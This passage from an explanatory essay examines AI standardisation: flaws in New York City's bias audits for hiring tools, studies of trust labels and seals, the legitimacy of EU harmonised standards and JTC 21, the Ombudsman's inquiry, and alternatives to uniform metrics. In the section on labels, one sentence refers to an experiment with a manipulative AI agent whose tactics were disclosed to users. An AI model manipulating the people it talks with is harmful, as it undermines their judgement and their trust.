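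The European Commission also defines accuracy more broadly than the expert group did in ALTAI's glossary, as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. The share of correct predictions is only one possible measure of that ability. A hiring tool that rejects everyone could therefore be right in most cases and still be inaccurate.

As with ALTAI, this flexibility makes sense because no single threshold would suit every use, so the standards must let providers choose from a range of technical options. For human oversight, flexibility is probably unavoidable, because an acceptable rate of missed errors depends on how much harm each error does. For bias, a provider may choose whichever metric makes its product look best. A law could prevent this by making everyone calculate the same metric, even without a pass mark, and New York City has tried that approach.

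### New York City's bias formula

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

The law requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For tools that produce a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 still complies.

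The formula for scores can miss bias at the point where employers make decisions. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.02/0.08 = 0.25. The audit would correctly report a ratio of 1 but would not show that women were less likely to get an interview.

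In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the denominator is the selection rate of the most-selected group. Auditors had interpreted the rule differently, mostly in deciding which groups could serve as the comparison.

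The choice of comparison group can decide whether a tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule. Suppose 50% of White applicants, 40% of Black applicants and four of the five applicants from a very small group advance. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 if the auditor compares them with the small group, but 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if the auditor compares them with White applicants.

Missing data caused even more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, and all of them could belong to the group in question, then

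selected / (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose 40 of 100 women advance, the men's rate is 50%, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 27% (40/150), if all 50 were women who were rejected, to 60% (90/150), if all 50 were women who advanced. The published impact ratio is 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2 if the men's rate stays the same. Under this kind of extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the others.

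The law also lets auditors use invented "test data" when there aren't enough real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually show little bias, even if the real tool is biased. Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data from few or none of its own applicants.

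### What the law achieved

The law made new information public. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Because auditors had to publish similar figures, the researchers could combine them and discover that auditors were applying the formula inconsistently. This would have been much harder if each auditor had chosen its own metric.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other employers.

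These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said they weren't. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no audit and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

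Employers also had reasons to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Federal agencies' retreat from the four-fifths rule in 2026 may have reduced that risk, but private lawsuits remain possible.

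The nine low ratios and the 53% of audits conflict less than they first appear to. An audit covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations has 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. Whether a tool "passes" therefore depends heavily on whether an evaluator looks at single ratios or whole audits.

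Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller audited it in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

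The law did little for applicants' agency. Its supporters expected people to read the audits and avoid biased tools, but trained students often couldn't find the audits within half an hour. Wright and colleagues add that an applicant who did find one would have nothing to compare it with, because employers don't have to report how biased their human recruiters are. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The published audits don't show whether discrimination in hiring has gone up or down.

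### Combining the two approaches

The AI Act avoids some of New York's problems. It puts most duties on providers, who have better access to a tool's data and software than the employers who buy it. A provider that decides a listed use isn't high-risk must document its reasons, show them to authorities on request, and register the system. This exemption doesn't cover tools that profile job applicants. However, the Act doesn't require providers to publish their bias results, so European researchers won't be able to check them as Gerchick and colleagues checked New York's.

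A stronger system would combine the Act's wider coverage with published results from a common set of metrics. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public repository, a standard machine-readable format and a ban on overwriting old audits. Auditors should also measure selection at the cut-off that employers use.

Wright and colleagues suggest adding a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is arbitrary. This would stop employers from complying with the law just by publishing a very poor result. But lawmakers should first settle how to treat small groups and missing data, since either can move a ratio across 0.8. Otherwise, an employer could pass by choosing a favourable comparison group without changing whom it hires.

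## Whether standardised assessment earns trust and legitimacy

A law could require every hiring tool to reach an impact ratio of 0.8. A job applicant might still ask whether she can trust a tool that passes, meaning whether she has good reason to rely on it. She might also question the legitimacy of the requirement and ask why she should accept a number that other people chose for her. Legitimacy depends on who made a rule, how they made it and what it achieves.

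### The argument from trust

The case for standardised assessment usually starts from how little most people can find out for themselves:

1. People who use an AI system, or are affected by it, mostly can't inspect it.
2. They could still judge it well if they had evidence that let them compare it with other systems.
3. Such evidence is useful only if it comes from an assessor they have reason to believe.
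4. Well-founded trust in AI systems therefore requires standardised assessment by credible assessors.

Mehrotra and colleagues defend the general idea that people need an accurate assessment of a system's trustworthiness to form adequate expectations of it.

A rejected job or loan applicant sees only her own result, which isn't enough to judge the AI system behind it. Tools that give quick feedback are easier to judge. Someone who uses an AI system to write spreadsheet formulas can check the totals, and after a few weeks she may know more about its reliability on her own work than she could learn from a certificate. People also rely on intermediaries. Most patients, for example, decide whether they trust a hospital and leave it to assess the scanner. Standardised assessment therefore isn't necessary for all well-founded trust, but it could matter a great deal where errors are rare, severe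 or invisible to the people they harm.

Standardised assessments can produce comparable results that are still wrong. Benchmarks for the same criterion often rank models differently. Requiring everyone to use the same benchmark would end the disagreement, but it wouldn't show that the benchmark was valid.

It must also be clear which system the evidence describes. Ferrario gives the example of a vendor that offers airports two face recognition systems. Both use the same underlying models and went through the same tests, but one is faster and costs much more. The authorities consider them the same device because passengers have to queue anyway, while the vendor insists they are different products. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no criterion of its own for settling such disputes. A certificate for one version of a system may therefore be weak evidence about the version that a particular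 airport or hospital uses.

The need for a credible assessor may be the hardest to meet. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about how their companies handle AI. Ten said they had to have blind faith in other companies' compliance, and two reported financial pressure on auditors to sign off. The researchers recruited people through their own networks, so the interviews don't show how common either problem is.

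An experiment outside AI suggests that the pressure on auditors is serious but fixable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

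New York employers also hire their own bias auditors, and the AI Act generally lets a provider that needs a notified body choose which one. Regulators could copy the Gujarat reforms, but repeat measurements only expose a dishonest auditor if everyone measures the same way. This is a good reason to standardise test methods, even where nobody can agree on a pass mark.

### Experiments on labels

Most people will never read an audit, so some organisations summarise the result in a label or seal. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Labels increased people's stated trust and willingness to use AI in both situations, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could address concerns about privacy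 and data protection more easily than doubts about a model's performance.

A later preregistered online study, *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), was less encouraging. It found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, although trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

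People can believe a label without changing how they respond to the content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far views moved or how accurate people thought the message was.

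These labels identified a message's origin, not its quality, so the result may not apply to certificates. More specific information can have a large effect, as it did in the 2026 experiment where the interface disclosed a manipulative agent's tactics during the conversation.

Survey experiments like these can't establish whether labels raise trust only where it is deserved. Someone who sees nothing but a seal can't react differently to a deserved seal and an undeserved one. The answer depends on how often the scheme labels bad systems, and on which companies apply. Suppose there are 100 good hiring tools and 100 bad ones:

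| Invented scheme | Good tools with a label | Bad tools with a label | Share of labelled tools that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, every vendor applies | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Lenient, every vendor applies | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Lenient, 20 good and 60 bad vendors apply | 18 | 36 | 33% |

In the bottom row, the assessor is as lenient as in the row above, but vendors of bad tools are more eager to get a label. Of the 146 unlabelled tools, 82 (56%) are good, a higher share than among the labelled ones, so an employer who preferred labelled tools would do worse than one who avoided them.

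*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites' privacy seals with separate data on which sites were safe. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, a large certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The study is old and doesn't concern AI, but it checked labels against an independent measure of what they were supposed to indicate. A regulator could test an AI certifier more directly by submitting some systems with known faults and publishing how many passed.

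### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the Act treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, which they consider a simplistic idea of trust. They also reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI and concluded that the EU's prospects of creating trust through regulation are uncertain. People might trust systems more or less than they should.

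A system's risk can be legally acceptable even when some people have good reason not to rely on it. A health authority might accept software that misses one heart attack in 500 because nurses working alone would miss more. If most of the patients it misses are women with unusual symptoms, a woman with such symptoms still has good reason not to rely on it. The legal judgement is also either yes or no, whereas people can sensibly rely on a system a little, a lot, or only for certain tasks.

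A defender of the Act could reply that keeping unacceptable systems off the market is useful whether or not it makes anyone more trusting. That seems right, so the objection applies more to the word "trustworthy" on a certificate than to the assessment behind it. A certificate that named the tested use, the groups of people covered and the main remaining risks would offer a more limited assurance but be more useful to people.

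### Three sources of legitimacy

Even an accurate assessment can lack legitimacy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, participation (input) and results (output). Vivien Schmidt later added a third, the quality of the procedure between them, which she called throughput.

- Participation: the people a rule affects, or their representatives, have a real say in it.
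- Procedure: decisions follow fair rules, and outsiders can find out who decided what and why.
- Results: the rule achieves its purpose, such as reducing discrimination, at a reasonable cost.

The three can conflict. For example, an open assembly might agree on a test for bias that no laboratory can run, even if a closed committee of engineers could write an excellent one.

All three matter for the EU's harmonised standards, because private organisations write them but companies that follow them gain a legal presumption of conformity. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, considers the process heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies.

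The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that the EU's AI Act in effect hands political decisions to standards bodies, which makes it unlikely that fundamental rights will be properly protected. The EU's system for product rules assumes that public institutions make the political decisions and standards bodies make only technical ones. But technical standards can involve political choices. In lending, for example, different people would get loans under a standard that required equal error rates than under one that required equal approval rates. Engineers can explain the consequences of each standard, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide which one to adopt.

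### The defence of standards bodies

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission defended industry's role in writing the standards. It argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialists, many of whom work in industry, and that companies will be the standards' main users. It also said the process aims for consensus, which makes it harder for one company to force a text through. Outsiders can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry before the national standards bodies vote.

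The Commission also disputes that industry dominates, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure is hard to interpret because the Commission gives neither a response rate nor a count for each category. "Independents" might also include consultants with industry clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory had asked that consultants disclose their clients.

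Some groups outside big business do have influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment standards. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund this work through average yearly grants of about €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions, although that money has to cover standards of every kind. Only the national bodies vote on the final standards, so these groups depend on persuading others.

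Review by the Commission is probably the strongest safeguard. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, who cannot vote or take part in drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials checked all the drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. After a harmonised standard takes effect, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it.

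Under the checklist the Commission will use for its final review, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. Its requirements should concern the product and its design, not a company's competence or resources. These criteria suit a robustness test better than human oversight, which depends heavily on the skills and workload of the people using the product.

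But the Commission also says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard complies with the law and followed the right procedure. So if several bias metrics or error limits would comply, the Commission would leave the choice to the standards bodies.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, announced that she had asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. Her office investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The case began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory in July 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, along with minutes and working documents, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

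The Commission answered that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. JTC 21's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else took part, or whom they work for, when they use information from outside the official minutes. Outsiders also cannot access working documents. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had earlier described transparency as a key principle for standards organisations.

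The legal dispute centred on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The complaint relied on *James Elliott Construction* (2016) to argue that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The Commission argued that this interest applies only after a standard takes legal effect, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the same public interest covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

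Her decision of 25 November, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of standards, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use its available means to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

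The decision is good evidence that the Commission did not neglect its duties, but a procedure can be too closed without amounting to maladministration. EN 18286, the quality management standard, has had legal effect since October, and the public still has no official list of who wrote it and whom they worked for.

Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objects that those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies and their expertise. However, a committee can disclose its members' interests without excluding anyone. It could let company engineers take part, publish their employers' names, and record the reasons for each decision without attributing remarks, so that experts could still speak freely about weaknesses in their employers' products.

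Speed also threatens fair procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations had a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. CEN and CENELEC called the step exceptional and said it balanced timely delivery with inclusiveness, but it gave experts outside the small group less chance to influence the texts.

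### Benchmarks and power

Companies and researchers can turn a test into a standard by all using it, without any official procedure. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that prominent AI benchmarks have become standards this way. Labs with the best scores gain prestige, citations and trust, so other labs design their models to compete on the same tests. As competitive models become more expensive, the rewards increasingly go to a few well-funded companies.

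Branford and Kraft draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described oppression as social processes that limit people's ability to develop and express themselves. They argue that benchmarking may involve four of her five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. They say it can harm smaller labs, marginalised researchers and marginalised users, even if nobody intends it. For example, reviewers expect results on a popular benchmark because everyone reports them, so researchers keep reporting them.

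Their evidence includes a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which contained disproportionately many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks. They also describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the company Epoch AI, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. The two companies kept the partnership secret until o3's release, and their agreement that OpenAI would not train on the benchmark was only verbal.

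These cases show that a benchmark's sponsor and designers should be public, but not that shared tests generally favour the powerful. Without shared tests, buyers would have to rely on vendors' internal tests, which outsiders can't repeat, and an unknown lab would find it harder to prove that its model was good. In New York, a shared formula let university researchers expose inconsistent audits. The argument that shared tests favour the powerful is most convincing when a few organisations control the test, the model and the publicity.

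### The proposed reform

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation on standardisation to replace the 2012 one. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, let other standards organisations contribute, and clarify when it may use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards aren't ready.

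Common specifications would give more responsibility to a public institution, which is easier to hold to account than a private committee. Admitting other standards organisations could widen participation, or let large companies take their proposals to whichever body suits them. Four years is also still slow for AI. A standard begun in October 2026 would be ready in October 2030, almost three years after the duties for hiring tools take effect.

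The proposal contains new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), an OpenForum Europe article that welcomes the reform. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business associations, supports the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of smaller companies. The association SMEunited warns in *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a sponsored statement published by EUbusiness, that the reform could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

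### Alternatives to uniform metrics

Even if committees were faster and more open, one metric would still rarely suit every use. Four alternatives leave more of the choice of metric to others.

A standard could specify what organisations report and let each place choose its own metric. McCormack and colleagues cite a proposal for standards bodies to require ethical disclosures and minimum standards for testing, documentation and public reporting, and Ferrario also favours standard, auditable reports. For the lender in the section on fairness, eight numbers would provide much of what is needed: how many people in each group would and would not repay, and how many of each it approved. Anyone could use them to calculate all the group metrics that conflicted in that section, so a regulator and an applicants' group could apply different definitions of fairness to the same evidence. But somebody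 still has to act on the numbers, and a lender left to choose its own metric will probably choose one it passes. It is also often unknown whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Participatory assessment lets affected people help choose the criteria. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of their own priorities, such as how to weigh travel distance against need. A vote among the models then decided where each donation should go. People without technical training can therefore set priorities precisely enough for software to use. The resulting rule has a strong claim to legitimacy among participants, but the process takes time, and whoever invites the participants can influence the outcome. Two employers that consulted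 different applicants might also adopt rules that nobody could compare.

Sector rules can tie a threshold to a particular harm. A health regulator could use hospital data to set a maximum rate of missed heart attacks, a limit that would make no sense for a hiring tool. Sector regulators often already have inspectors and legal powers. This approach suits general-purpose models poorly, because the same chatbot may give medical, legal and career advice. A regulator that works closely with one industry may also come to share its view of which risks are acceptable.

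Independent auditors with proper access can check a company's claims instead of relying on its summary. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to send a system inputs and read its outputs. With access to its inner workings, training data and documentation, they can find faults that ordinary queries miss. But companies worry about trade secrets and security, and few organisations have the skills for such audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a public benchmarking institute, which could address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately and add substantive tests to JTC 21's standards on procedures and documents. That would also help auditors decide what counts as fair, which access alone doesn't settle. Two auditors who knew everything about the lender's system could still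 disagree, one passing it because its error rates are equal and the other failing it because its approval rates aren't.
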